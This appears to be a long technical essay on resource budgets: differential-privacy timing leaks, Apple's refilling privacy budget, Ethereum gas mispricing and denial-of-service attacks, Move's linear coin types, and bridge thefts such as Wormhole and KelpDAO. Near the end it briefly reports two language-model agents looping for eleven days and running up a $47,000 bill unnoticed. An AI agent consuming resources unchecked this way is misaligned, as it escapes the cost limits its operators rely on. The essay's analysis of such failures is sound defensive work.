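Whole-number noise avoids the gaps but can leak information through timing. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (Ratliff and Vadhan, 2024) reports that Jin and colleagues could learn the size of such noise from the time it took to generate. If the published count is 57 and the timing shows that the noise was either +7 or −7, the true count must be 50 or 64.

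### Random delays

Fixing the running time, as Fuzz does, is stricter than differential privacy requires. Every computation has to take as long as the slowest one, and the system has to either reveal an upper limit on the size of the database or leave out some records. Ratliff and Vadhan instead treat the running time as a second result and add noise to it. Their definition of *timing privacy* requires that if two databases differ in one record and give the same answer, any given running time has a similar probability for both.

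The method resembles the one for answers. A programmer works out the most that one record can change the running time of each operation, and adds up these limits for operations that run in sequence. The program then waits a random time before it releases the answer.

For example, suppose one record can change the running time by at most 50 instructions and ε for timing is 0.1. Laplace noise then needs a scale of 50/0.1 = 500 instructions. Since a delay cannot be negative, the program adds the noise to a standard delay of, say, 5,000 instructions, and replaces any negative total with 0. The chance of a negative total is ½ · e^(−10), or about 1 in 44,000. Because of such cases, the guarantee needs a small additional term δ:

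```
Pr[q(b) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[q(b′) ∈ S] + δ
```

A designer can choose the privacy levels for timing and for answers separately. This is useful because more timing privacy only makes the wait longer, whereas more privacy for the answer makes it less accurate.

However, processing the answer further can destroy timing privacy, though it can never weaken the ordinary guarantee for answers. For example, a program that returns its whole input has perfect timing privacy, because its running time, even if it depends on the input, reveals nothing that the output doesn't. If a second program then deletes the output, an observer sees only the running time, which may reveal the whole input.

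Ratliff and Vadhan's proofs count instructions and assume that each takes the same time, but the attack with subnormal numbers shows that this is not true of real processors. They also built a prototype in OpenDP, a software library for differential privacy, that tracks the timing limits through a chain of operations and adds the delay. They present it only as a demonstration, with no guarantee against someone who measures actual time. In the approach's favor, they argue that it needs only an upper limit on one record's effect on running time, which seems feasible to estimate on real hardware.

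Ratliff and Vadhan (2025) show in *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* that if δ is 0 and the number of records is secret, a program that estimates this number must sometimes give a useless answer. Suppose the program can finish within 20 steps on an empty database. With δ = 0, anything that can happen on the empty database must still be possible after adding one record, then another, and so on up to a million. So the program must occasionally finish within 20 steps on a million records too, and return one of the few answers it could give that quickly on an empty database.

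How rare a useless answer can be depends on the computer. If its only source of randomness is one coin flip per step, any possible outcome within 20 steps has a probability of at least 2^(−20), about one in a million. The chance of a useless answer therefore never falls below that, however large the database. If the program knows the number of records n from the start and can draw a random number up to n in one step, the chance can shrink in proportion to a power of 1/n.

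Ratliff and Vadhan also give a method that achieves this. The program first makes a rough, private estimate of the number of records by checking whether it exceeds a threshold, doubling the threshold until the noisy answer is no. It then cuts the database down to the estimated size and runs a query whose time is fixed for that size. This method also works for sorting. Random delays cannot protect sorting if the number of records is secret and unlimited, because the time added by one more record grows with the length of the list.

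### A budget that refills every day

Correct sums and well-hidden running times do not help if someone keeps adding to the budget. In 2016, Apple announced that it would collect some data from its users with differential privacy. Each device adds noise to a record before sending it to Apple, and keeps a balance that limits how many records it sends. Apple did not publish the amounts, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out from the software and its configuration files:

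| Type of data | ε per record | Records per day | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Researchers commonly use such values of ε for a single record. But the software adds a new allowance every day, carries over any unused amount, and sets no lifetime limit. After t days, the configuration permits a total privacy loss of 16t.

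Over 30 days, this comes to 480. The actual maximum was lower. On macOS 10.12.3, it was 6 per day, or 180 over 30 days, because that version did not seem to collect links yet. On iOS 10.1.1, which sent links but only one new word a day, it was 14 per day, or 420 over 30 days. Even a total of 180 allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of e^180, a number with 79 digits, so the guarantee has no practical meaning.

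These totals are the maximum loss the system permits, and they do not show that Apple could identify anyone. Apple also sends the records without user or device identifiers. Tang and colleagues leave open how much protection this adds.

The daily refill mints new budget, and a type system that checks only spending would not detect a problem. The balance also counts records instead of privacy loss, so the software deducts 1 for a new word even though the loss is 2. Twice in six months, Tang and colleagues saw the balance jump upwards for reasons they could not explain, and anyone with administrator rights on the computer could raise it by hand. In a test version of iOS 11, the permitted daily privacy loss was at least 29 higher than before.

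Tang and colleagues asked Apple to publish the rate of privacy loss, let users adjust it, and set sensible limits per day and per device lifetime. If the lifetime limit were 10, a Mac that used its full allowance of 6 per day would reach it on the second day and could never contribute again. To keep collecting for years under such a limit, Apple would have to collect far fewer records from each device or add much more noise to each record.

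## Ethereum gas: a budget counted in units that are not time

Apple's software counted records, although it needed to limit privacy loss. Budgets often count a substitute because the real resource is harder to count, and they depend on a conversion table between the two. For years, attackers and researchers have been testing the conversion table for Ethereum's *gas*.

Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. Users can store programs on it, called *smart contracts*. Each computer that checks the ledger, called a *node*, reruns every program to confirm the result, so a slow program delays all of them. Running time mattered in the attacks on private databases because it leaked information, but here it is the resource that the budget should protect.

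### How a program spends gas

Each instruction has a fixed price in gas. Perez and Livshits (2020), in *Broken Metre*, give the example of a program that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the result at location 5:

```
PUSH1 0x02          3 gas
PUSH1 0x03          3 gas
MUL                 5 gas
PUSH1 0x05          3 gas
SSTORE         20,000 gas
```

The instructions cost 20,014 gas. Every transaction also paid a base charge of 21,000, so the total was 41,014. The sender sets a gas limit in advance, and the node subtracts each instruction's cost before executing it. With a limit of 41,000, this program would have 19,986 gas left when it reached `SSTORE`, and would stop there. The node would undo the program's changes, but the sender would still pay the fee. A price that varies with demand converts gas into ether, Ethereum's currency.

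Gas charges are fixed, so all nodes get the same count for a program. Under a limit in seconds, a fast computer might finish a program that a slow one had to stop, and the nodes would then disagree about the ledger. An overspend also happens at a definite instruction, so a node can always prevent it. The internal accounting is therefore exact, but how well it matches running time depends on the charges, which Ethereum's designers originally set with the aim of processing 1 gas per microsecond.

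### A bound proved before the program runs

Another way to limit a program's resource use is to prove a bound in advance. Resource Aware ML (RAML), a version of the functional language OCaml, infers such bounds automatically. *Towards Automatic Resource Bound Analysis for OCaml* (2016) explains that these bounds are polynomials in the sizes of the inputs.

The method attaches *potential*, a stock of resource units, to data. Suppose a function makes one recursive call for each element of a list, and each call uses 1 unit. If the list's type gives each element 1 unit of potential, a list of n elements has enough for all n calls. The analysis checks that the potential covers every step, so the initial potential is an upper bound on total resource use.

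*Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (2019) gives RAML's results for two versions of a function that finds the elements two lists share. For lists of n and m elements, one version makes at most 2m + n·m recursive calls and the other at most m + n. If n is 10 and m is 5, the bounds are 60 and 15.

*GASOL* (2019) describes a tool that infers gas bounds that depend on a contract's inputs, whereas the compiler for Solidity, Ethereum's most popular language, can produce only constant bounds. Such bounds are useful for a contract that loops over all its users, for example. When there are too many users, the loop always runs out of gas, which can lock the contract's money inside it. A gas limit above the inferred bound prevents this. *Running on Fumes* (2018) reports an analysis of this kind on 29,061 contracts.

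A proved bound needs no counter at run time, while a gas limit works even for programs that no tool can analyse. Both use units that somebody chose rather than time, so sixty recursive calls might take 60 microseconds, or far longer if each one reads from a disk.

### From gas to time

Suppose instruction i has price pᵢ and takes time tᵢ, and a program executes it nᵢ times within a budget G. Then:

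```
gas   =  n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …  ≤  G

time  =  n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + …
      =  n₁p₁ · (t₁/p₁)  +  n₂p₂ · (t₂/p₂)  + …
      ≤  G · (largest tᵢ/pᵢ)
```

A program's running time is at most the gas budget multiplied by the longest time any instruction takes per unit of gas. Without further restrictions on the program, no better bound is possible, because the program could use its whole budget on that instruction. The same calculation applies to a bound from RAML, with the costs in its cost model in place of gas.

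For example, let instruction A cost 3 gas and take 3 microseconds. Instruction B takes 2,000 microseconds, but someone has priced it at 20 gas instead of 2,000. With a budget of 6,000 gas:

| Program | Runs of A | Runs of B | Gas | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 2,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 6 ms |
| Mostly A | 1,980 | 3 | 6,000 | 12 ms |
| Only B | 0 | 300 | 6,000 | 600 ms |

At the correct price, the last program could run B only three times and would take 6 ms, so one wrong price multiplies the time bound by 100. A designer who measured only ordinary programs like the one in the second row would find them about twice as slow as expected and might miss the danger. Reducing the budget to 60 gas would restore the 6 ms limit, but ordinary programs could do almost nothing with so little gas. If B were free, the budget would not limit how often a program could run it.

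The tᵢ in the formula also has to be the longest time the instruction can take. That time may depend on its arguments, the computer, and whether the data is already in memory.

*GASOL* mentions looking for such programs by bounding the number of instructions instead of the gas. Code that executes many instructions for very little gas could be used in an attack.

### The attacks of 2016

In September 2016, an attacker flooded Ethereum with transactions that executed the instruction `EXTCODESIZE` many times. This instruction returns the size of another contract's code, which the node has to look up on its disk. At 20 gas each, about 1,500 of these instructions cost less than one US cent. When Perez and Livshits replayed the malicious transactions, they took around 20 to 80 seconds, while average transactions take a few milliseconds. The attack more than halved the rate at which the network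 produced *blocks*, the batches of transactions that make up the ledger.

A second attack used `SUICIDE`, now `SELFDESTRUCT`, which deletes a contract and sends its money to an address. The instruction was free, even when it made nodes create a new account at that address. The attacker paid a very small fee for the rest of each transaction, and the new accounts used up the nodes' memory.

Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2016) responded with new prices in *EIP-150*. An EIP, or Ethereum Improvement Proposal, is a design document for a change to the system.

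| Instruction | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|
| `EXTCODESIZE`, `EXTCODECOPY` (read a contract's code or its size) | 20 | 700 |
| `BALANCE` (reads an account's balance) | 20 | 400 |
| `SLOAD` (reads a contract's storage) | 50 | 200 |
| `CALL` and its variants (run another contract) | 40 | 700 |
| `SELFDESTRUCT` | 0 | 5,000, plus 25,000 if it creates an account |

The calculation behind these prices aimed to keep the data a node reads for one block below 8 MB.

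Changing the gas charges caused a problem for existing contracts. Many of them kept 40 gas for the charge on a call and passed on the rest. With 10,000 gas left, such a contract would try to pass on 9,960, but the call now required 700, so the program would run out of gas. Buterin therefore changed the rule for calls too. If a contract tries to pass on more than 63/64 of the gas left after the charge, the node reduces the amount to that limit, which is 9,155 gas here.

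The new prices did not stay accurate. Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-1884* tracked the running time of `SLOAD` relative to its price. This ratio fell from around 67 to 23 after EIP-150, but returned to its old level around block 5 million and reached about 150 by block 7 million. The database had grown while the price stayed the same. *EIP-1884* proposed multiplying the price by four and warned that it might need to rise again. In 2021, *EIP-2929* raised the prices of state-reading instructions by a further factor of about three.

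### A search for the slowest program

Perez and Livshits looked systematically for mispriced instructions. On a computer typical of those used for nodes, `ADD` cost 3 gas and took 82 nanoseconds on average. `BLOCKHASH`, which looks up an identifier of an earlier block, cost 20 gas and took 768 microseconds, or about 1,400 times as long per unit of gas. A proposal to raise its price to 800 gas had been in draft for more than two years.

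They then searched for whole programs that used as little gas per second as possible. With about 100 instructions to choose from at each position, they could not try every program, so they used a genetic algorithm:

1. Generate random programs, choosing instructions that are slow for their price more often.
2. Run each program and measure its gas per second.
3. Cut two programs at points where each has the same number of values in its working memory, and exchange the second halves.
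4. Replace some instructions with others that fit in the same place.
5. Repeat with the new programs.

The programs had about 4,000 instructions. They had no loops, because a loop might read the same data again and find it in the cache. In a separate test, large programs ran 24 to 33 times faster when the operating system had cached their data in memory.

An average transaction on this computer ran at about 20 million gas per second. The first generation of programs ran at 1.25 million, and the slowest, in generation 243, at about 107,000, which is nearly 190 times slower than average. They used 9.9 million gas, almost a full block at the time, and took 93 seconds, although the network produced a new block every 13 seconds or so. Perez and Livshits also tested the malicious programs on other node software:

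| Software | Time for 10 million gas |
|---|---|
| Aleth, for which they optimized the programs | 93.6 s |
| Geth | 75.6 s |
| Parity | 47.1 s |
| Parity, on a more powerful computer | 18.2 s |
| Geth, after a fix | 3.3 s |

They estimated that an attacker could have spent about 74 US cents per block to make nodes on ordinary hardware fall behind. They could not tell how many nodes ran on such hardware. Their search might also have missed an even slower program, so the worst case could be worse than the one they found.

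Geth's developers fixed the problem by speeding up access to storage, without changing any prices. The time bound depends on tᵢ/pᵢ, so faster software helps as much as a higher price, and it doesn't break existing contracts. But nodes that run the old software remain vulnerable.

### Setting prices from measured time

Ethereum's next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, includes new prices for reading and writing the database. Silva, Ng and Dietrichs (2025), in *EIP-8038*, calculate them from measurements:

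```
price in gas = running time in seconds × 75,000,000
```

An operation that takes 40 microseconds would therefore cost 3,000 gas. To find the running time, the researchers build test blocks that repeat an operation different numbers of times and estimate how much time each repetition adds. They use a database as large as Ethereum's was in March 2026. In general, everyone's gas cost is based on the running time in the slowest node software.

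This applies the worst-ratio rule. If the gas charge for every instruction followed it, no instruction would take more than 1/75,000,000 of a second per unit of gas, and a block of 150 million gas would take at most two seconds. That limit would hold only as long as the tests included the slowest realistic case and the database grew no larger than the one tested.

Silva and Dietrichs (2025), in *EIP-8007*, list all the proposed changes, which are still preliminary. Among them are:

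| Operation | Current price | Proposed price |
|---|---|---|
| First access to an account in a transaction | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| First access to a storage location | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Surcharge for changing a stored value | 2,800 | 10,000 |
| Creating a storage location | 20,000 | 97,920 |
| Creating an account | 25,000 | 183,600 |

The last two prices are based on storage rather than running time. Creating an account is quick, but nodes have to store it indefinitely, so the proposal charges 1,530 gas per byte and counts this *state gas* separately.

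*EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) reports measurements that support counting each resource separately. In 2025, storage writes used 34.9% of execution gas on Ethereum, while computation and storage reads used the largest shares on Base, a related network. Ethereum's mix also shifted as its block gas limit doubled that year. A change in the mix doesn't affect the worst-case bound, but it changes how much of each resource an average unit of gas represents.

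The proposed gas amounts for pure computation have changed more than once. A 2025 draft of *EIP-7904* by Glen, Glen and Silva would have lowered `ADD` from 3 gas to 1 and `DIV` from 5 to 1. Later revisions proposed increases for some operations. According to Silva and Dietrichs, the current version recommends no changes, because all the operations tested reach 100 million gas per second at their present gas amounts when run on newly optimized software.

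In *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation replayed past transactions with the new prices to find out which contracts the upgrade might break. Most transactions were unaffected, and many of the rest needed only a higher gas limit. A small number of contracts may fail at any limit, typically because they contain fixed amounts of gas, such as the 2,300 that two common Solidity functions pass on with a payment. Contracts had the same weakness in 2016.

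### Cheap to run, expensive to prove

Even gas prices that match running time exactly may be wrong for another resource. *Rollups* process transactions outside Ethereum and post them there in batches. Some also post a cryptographic proof, often called a zero-knowledge proof, that the results are correct. Checking the proof is quick, but producing it takes much more work than running the transactions.

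Chaliasos, Swann and colleagues (2025), in *Unaligned Incentives*, counted the processor cycles that a proving system needs for each unit of gas:

| Operation | Gas | Cycles per gas |
|---|---|---|
| `CREATE` (creates a contract) | 32,000 | 0.05 |
| `SSTORE` | 21,000 | 0.23 |
| `JUMPDEST` (marks a place to jump to) | 1 | 1,040 |
| `MODEXP` (computes a power and takes the remainder) | 200 | 2,962 |

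A sample of 100 ordinary Ethereum blocks averaged 16.6 cycles per gas, and one graphics processor took an average of 319 seconds to prove each block. The researchers then filled blocks with copies of a single operation that is slow to prove. A block of pairing operations, which some cryptographic contracts use, took 3,966 seconds, about 12 times the average.

For a block of `MODEXP` operations, the reported delay is 94 times the normal proving time, and the reported loss is $42.26 after fees of $0.80. This is an extrapolation, because the prover crashed after 10,266 seconds. By then it had run 32 times as long as for an average block, so the slowdown is real, but the exact factor is uncertain. The estimate relies on cycle counts, and a million cycles took from 0.7 to 2.6 seconds in the other test blocks.

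Rollups have tried different remedies. zkSync Era sets its own prices based on proving cost, which may break contracts written for Ethereum's prices. Polygon zkEVM charges the actual proving cost afterwards. This prevents losses, but users don't know the fee in advance, and an expensive block still causes a delay.

Chaliasos and colleagues also found a similar gap for data. A rollup can post only a limited amount of data per batch, so an attacker can fill the space with transactions that execute almost nothing but carry random bytes, which do not compress. These transactions use too little gas to raise the rollup's gas price. On most of the rollups they studied, blocking other users for up to 30 minutes would cost less than 2 ether. They recommend separate prices for execution, data and proving, but say that adjusting each price independently would not fully solve the problem, because the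 use of one resource affects the others.

Ethereum's own nodes might eventually check proofs instead of rerunning every transaction. Glen and colleagues considered this too distant to affect their prices, and none of the Glamsterdam proposals sets prices by proving cost. The Ethereum Foundation's *Repricings for block proving (Part 2)* (2026) describes tools for measuring the worst cases. *Repricings for block proving (Part 1)* points out that an operation that is overpriced for proving would probably keep its price, because the fee still has to cover ordinary execution. As long as each operation has a single price, that price has to cover the higher of the two costs.

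## Digital coins in Move and assets held on another chain

Ethereum itself tracks ether balances, but anyone can write a contract that issues another currency. Such a contract usually stores balances as ordinary numbers in a table, which the contract's code must update correctly on every deposit, withdrawal and transfer. In Move, another language for smart contracts, a coin is a value of a linear type, and a payment moves the coin itself. Facebook and its partners developed Move for Libra, a now-defunct payment project, and the Aptos and Sui blockchains use the language today.

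### Only one module can make a coin

A Move program consists of *modules*, which declare types and functions. Blackshear, Dill and colleagues (2020), in *Resources*, present Libra's coin module, which looks like this in simplified form:

```
resource Coin      { value: u64 }
resource MarketCap { total_value: u64 }

fun deposit(target: &mut Coin, c: Coin)            // merges c into target
fun withdraw(source: &mut Coin, amt: u64): Coin    // splits off a new coin
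fun mint(amt: u64): Coin                           // only for authorized users
```

The keyword `resource` makes a type linear. Code can move a coin into a variable, another function or an account's storage, but it cannot copy the coin, overwrite it or finish a function while still holding it. Newer versions of Move express the same rule through *abilities*. According to Zellic's *The Billion Dollar Bug*, other modules can copy a value only if its type has the `copy` ability and discard it only if its type has `drop`, and coins have neither.

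Linearity alone would not stop another module from writing `Coin { value: 1000000 }`. Move therefore lets only the module that declares a type build its values, take them apart or access their fields. Other modules have to call the functions above. `withdraw` may create a coin because it reduces another by the same amount, and `mint` checks the caller's permission and adds the new amount to `MarketCap`.

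Blackshear and colleagues use a savings bank to compare Move with Solidity. In Solidity, the bank's `withdraw` function looks up the customer's credit, sends the money and then sets the credit to zero. Sending money can run the recipient's code, which can call `withdraw` again before the credit changes. A flaw of this kind led to the theft of over $60 million from a fund called the DAO. In Move, a customer who deposits a coin receives a `Credit` resource, and `withdraw` uses it up before paying out. For the same reason, Tov and Pucella's wrapper changes its flag before it releases a value.

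Move also handles exceptions simply. If a transaction fails, the system undoes all its changes, so every coin returns to where it was stored before the transaction began. This works because the coins exist only on the ledger. A program that closes a file or calls an outside service cannot undo those actions this way.

### Conserving coins and conserving amounts

To prove that Move conserves resources, Blackshear and colleagues give each new resource a unique tag, which exists only in the proof. They show that for every run of a program:

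```
tags at the end = (tags at the start ∪ tags created) \ tags destroyed
```

Only the module that declares a type can create or destroy its tags. Suppose Alice's account holds coin a, worth 10, and Bob's holds coin c. When Alice sends 4 to Bob, `withdraw` creates coin b, then `deposit` adds b's value to c and destroys b. The tags at the end are ({a, c} ∪ {b}) \ {b} = {a, c}, the same as at the start.

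The equation counts resources, not money. If `withdraw` reduced Alice's coin by 4 but returned a coin worth 7, the tags would be the same. Conserving money requires another property:

```
sum of the values of all coins = total_value
```

Since no code outside the coin module can change a coin, it is enough to check that every function in the module preserves the equation. When `withdraw` takes 4 from a coin worth 10, the two resulting coins are worth 6 + 4 = 10. When `mint` creates a coin worth 5, both sides of the equation grow by 5.

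Every module needs its own check of this kind. Blackshear and colleagues point out that Move would accept a bank whose deposit function begins with `let amt = 7`, so it credits every customer with 7 coins regardless of how many they deposit. This bank cannot create coins, but its customers' balances can add up to more coins than it holds.

### Checking the bytecode again

Anyone can publish a program on an open blockchain, and an attacker could bypass the Move compiler by hand-writing *bytecode*, the lower-level code that the blockchain runs. Move therefore checks linearity again in the bytecode before a module can run. Blackshear and colleagues contrast this with Flint and Obsidian, two contract languages that enforce linearity in the source but compile to a form without the same protection.

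Move's bytecode verifier runs about a dozen checks. One of them follows every path through a function and records whether each variable holds a value, holds none, or might hold one. If a variable holds or might still hold a coin when the function returns, the verifier rejects the module.

Users have to trust the verifier instead of the compiler. In March 2023, Zellic reported a flaw that made the verifier miss a possible path through certain functions, leaving some code unchecked. An attacker could have taken out a *flash loan*, which the borrower has to repay within the same transaction, and discarded the object that enforced repayment. Sui's developers fixed the flaw five days after the report. The conservation theorem does not depend on the verifier, because it describes a version of Move that checks every step at run time. Real systems use the verifier so they can skip most of those checks.

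The rule against copying has failed on Flow, a blockchain whose language, Cadence, also has resource types. According to Coinlive, an attacker in December 2025 disguised resources as ordinary data and duplicated them. Flow (2026) put the loss at about $3.9 million and reported that operators halted the network within six hours.

### Cetus: real coins, false credit

Cetus is an exchange on Sui. Users deposit coins in a pool, and the exchange records how much *liquidity* each has provided, which determines how much they can withdraw. On 22 May 2025, an attacker drained several pools. The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* put the loss at $223 million.

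The exchange calculates the deposit required for the amount of liquidity a user requests. According to Cetus, a library function that should have detected numbers too large to store had an incorrect check. The effect was similar to using a calculator that keeps only the last three digits. It would compute 334 × 3 as 002 instead of 1,002, so the exchange would require a deposit of 2 coins instead of 1,002.

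A simplified pool shows how the attacker could profit. Suppose it holds 1,000 coins and has issued 1,000 shares. The attacker pays in 1 coin, and the faulty calculation credits 999,000 shares:

```
attacker's part of the pool = 999,000 / 1,000,000 = 99.9%
attacker can withdraw       = 99.9% of 1,001 coins ≈ 1,000 coins
```

There are 1,001 coins before and after the withdrawal. The attacker's coins are real, and no code has copied or lost any, so Move's conservation theorem still holds. Cetus made an error like the one in the bank with `let amt = 7`, but it was much harder to find.

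Move stops a program when ordinary addition, subtraction or multiplication overflows. But as HackenProof notes, many financial programs use their own libraries for very large numbers, and a logic error there can escape this protection. Dedaub's *$200M Cetus AMM Hack* traces the faulty check to when the developers moved their code from Aptos to Sui. Auditors had recommended overflow detection for the Aptos version, and the Sui version's detection function contained a new bug. Three later audits missed it, possibly because the library was outside their scope.

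This theft could not happen if someone who adds liquidity and immediately removes it never got back more than they paid in. Blackshear and colleagues describe the Move Prover, which can verify such properties, but someone has to state the property, and the proof has to cover the arithmetic library too.

The records can also be wrong even if every calculation is correct. *BlueMove Was Not an Overflow Bug*, a post on Sui's forum, describes the loss of 714,000 SUI, Sui's own currency, from another exchange. Two versions of the exchange's program used the same pool but kept the pool's coins in different places. The older version replaced the pool's recorded reserve with the much smaller amount in its own store. Linear types ensured that each coin was in only one place, but they did not ensure that the recorded reserve matched the coins in the pool.

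### Wormhole: coins without a deposit

A *bridge* lets people use an asset from one blockchain on another. Wormhole, for example, connects Ethereum and Solana. A user locks ether in a contract on Ethereum, and the bridge mints the same amount of *wrapped ether* on Solana. Whoever returns the wrapped ether can collect real ether on Ethereum.

Solana does not use Move. Blackshear and colleagues listed it in 2020 as a blockchain that supported Move contracts, but its programs normally run as a different bytecode. Zellic's *Move Fast and Break Things Pt 1* says this bytecode does not undergo Move's type checks. The Wormhole theft is still relevant because any coin type, including Move's, would have the same boundary with the other blockchain.

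In February 2022, an attacker used a counterfeit input to get past the Wormhole bridge's verification step on Solana, as CertiK's *Wormhole Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis* describes. The bridge then accepted a false message and minted 120,000 wrapped ether, worth about $320 million, although nobody had locked any ether to back it. The attacker exchanged 93,750 of them for real ether, according to FXStreet's *Wormhole token bridge loses $321M in largest hack so far in 2022* (2022). Jump Crypto, a company that supported Wormhole, later replaced 120,000 ether, as Sophos' *Wormhole cryptotrading company turns over $340,000,000 to criminals* reports.

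If the bridge had exactly N ether locked and N wrapped ether in circulation beforehand, its accounts changed as follows:

| Event | Issued on Solana | Locked on Ethereum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | N | N | 0 |
| False mint | N + 120,000 | N | 120,000 |
| Attacker redeems 93,750 | N + 26,250 | N − 93,750 | 120,000 |
| Jump Crypto adds 120,000 | N + 26,250 | N + 26,250 | 0 |

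The shortfall is 120,000 ether from the moment of the false mint. Redeeming wrapped ether reduces both columns equally, so the shortfall stays the same and redemptions only determine who bears the loss. Without a rescue, the last holders to redeem would have found no ether left. The extra coins were an example of the earlier mismatch in which a token has no resource.

### A rule that spans two ledgers

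A wrapped asset is fully backed if:

```
amount issued here ≤ amount locked there
```

Since messages between blockchains take time, the order of a bridge's steps matters. For a transfer to Solana, the bridge locks the ether before minting wrapped ether, and for a transfer back, it destroys the wrapped ether before releasing the real ether. If a message is lost after the first step, some ether is stuck, but the locked ether still covers all the wrapped ether. With the order reversed, a lost message would leave wrapped ether without backing.

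A message is ordinary data, which anyone can copy, so the bridge also has to record which messages it has already processed. Otherwise, one deposit could lead to two mints. The bridge must also wait until the first blockchain can no longer undo the deposit.

Suppose both blockchains used Move. A programmer could then enforce some of these rules with types:

```
verify : Message → Deposit
mint   : Deposit → Coin<WrappedEther>
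```

If `Deposit` is a resource that only `verify` can create, every mint needs a `Deposit`, and no program can use the same `Deposit` twice. But the type checker cannot read the other ledger, so it cannot check that a `Deposit` corresponds to locked ether. Likewise, a type checker on Ethereum could ensure that the contract sends a message only after it locks ether, but not that the program on Solana rejects other messages. The inequality compares a number on one ledger with a number on the other, and each type system covers only one of them. The same problem arises whenever a program adds to a budget based on an outside report, such as when it credits an AI agent's earnings.

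Wormhole's bug was in the code that served as `verify`. Stricter types might have prevented that substitution, but they would not have prevented the loss of a similar amount in April 2026, when the signature on the message was valid.

### KelpDAO: a valid signature on a false message

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its users have deposited. To use rsETH on other blockchains, people locked it in a contract on Ethereum. On 18 April 2026, that contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, in response to a forged message. This attack violated the same inequality as the Wormhole attack, but by reducing the amount locked rather than increasing the amount issued.

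LayerZero, whose system carried the message, reported that attackers had tricked one of its developers six weeks before the attack and gained access to its servers. They altered the servers that supplied LayerZero's verifier with data about the other blockchain, so that these sent false data to the verifier but correct data to the monitoring tools. They also overloaded an outside data source, which left the verifier with only the altered servers. The verifier then signed the forged message.

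KelpDAO's contract required only this one signature. LayerZero blamed that configuration, and KelpDAO replied that it was LayerZero's default, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack* states that the contracts performed exactly as written. The loss makes up most of the nearly $329 million that bridges had lost in 2026 by 19 May, according to Protos' *Bridge hacks back in vogue* (2026).

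### Getting better evidence of a deposit

After the attack, LayerZero announced that its verifier would stop signing messages for bridges that required only its signature. With a committee of signers, an attacker has to deceive or compromise several of them. If a bridge requires signatures from two independent signers, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that both are compromised that year is 0.01%. If both rely on the same servers, that chance may still be close to 1%. A bridge that needs every signature also stops working when one signer is offline. A committee doesn't protect a bridge if the receiving program fails to check the signatures properly, as happened at Wormhole.

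A second remedy is to have the receiving blockchain check the deposit. A contract there follows the other blockchain's agreed history and accepts a cryptographic proof that the deposit is part of it. This needs no committee, but the checking code is complicated, runs at the users' expense and becomes part of the trusted base. The code can also omit a necessary check. The bridge between Verus and Ethereum lost over $11 million in May 2026. Protos reports that, according to the security firm Blockaid, three of the bridge's verification steps worked, but the bridge did not check that the payouts matched the original transaction.

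Even a perfect proof shows only what the other ledger records. Some of the proceeds of the Flow attack left through bridges. A bridge that verified Flow's ledger correctly could have accepted a deposit of counterfeit coins, because the ledger recorded them as real.

Another safeguard is a *reserve attestation*, in which an outside party reports how much the bridge has locked. Before each mint, the program checks that the new total would not exceed the reported amount. This check would have blocked Wormhole's false mint if the report did not depend on the faulty verification. It would not have stopped the KelpDAO theft, which involved no mint. To prevent that theft, the contract on Ethereum would have needed a report of how much rsETH was still circulating on other chains before it released any.

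Such reports can also be out of date. Suppose a bridge has 100 ether locked and 100 issued when the report arrives. A user then redeems 20, so both amounts fall to 80. Until the next report, the program's record still shows 100 locked, so an attacker could use a false message to mint 20 without backing.

A limit on the minting rate needs no information from the other blockchain. It cannot prevent a false mint, but it can keep the loss small until somebody notices. In October 2026, an attacker used a fraudulent message to mint 10 million CYS, the token of a company called Cysic, on another blockchain. The Block's *Cysic suspends bridge after attacker mints tokens and moves $727,000 to Ethereum* (2026) gives the times:

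| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:31 | The attacker mints 10 million CYS |
| 8:36–8:59 | The attacker sells 7.2 million |
| 9:47 | Cysic freezes the remaining 2.8 million |

If the token contract had allowed only 1 million new CYS per clock hour, the attacker could have minted at most 2 million before the freeze, 1 million before nine o'clock and 1 million after. The limit would have to be in the token contract, because the attacker had already broken into a database behind the bridge's services and might have bypassed a limit in those services. KelpDAO's equivalent would be a limit on releases. Its emergency pause came 46 minutes after the theft and blocked two further attempts, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026), but the first message had already released all the stolen tokens.

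The limit must be low enough to keep the loss from a theft bearable, so honest users with large transfers must wait, and an attacker who can mint may use up the whole allowance. The program that enforces the limit can also contain mistakes. OpenZeppelin's *Critical Bug Patterns in Sui Move* describes a program that lets a user mint 1,000 tokens per period. It should reset the remaining allowance at the start of each period and deduct new tokens from it. Because of one wrong assignment, it deducts them from the permanent limit instead, so after the second period nobody can mint anything. The code compiles and runs without an error. This mistake makes the limit too strict, but Move's type checker would also accept a program that never deducted anything.

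## Spending limits for language-model agents written as Rust types

An Ethereum node knows what an instruction costs before it executes it. A program that calls a language model learns the exact cost only afterwards. The provider charges for each *text token*, a word or part of a word, in both the request and the answer, and nobody knows in advance how long the answer will be. (*Token* alone keeps its earlier meaning.)

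An *agent* is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets the answers determine what it does next, including whether to call the model again or start more agents. Costs can therefore grow while nobody is watching. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before the team found out from a $47,000 bill.

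In June 2026, an independent researcher published a preprint on such overruns, along with Token Budgets, a Rust library that represents an agent's allowance as an affine value.

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

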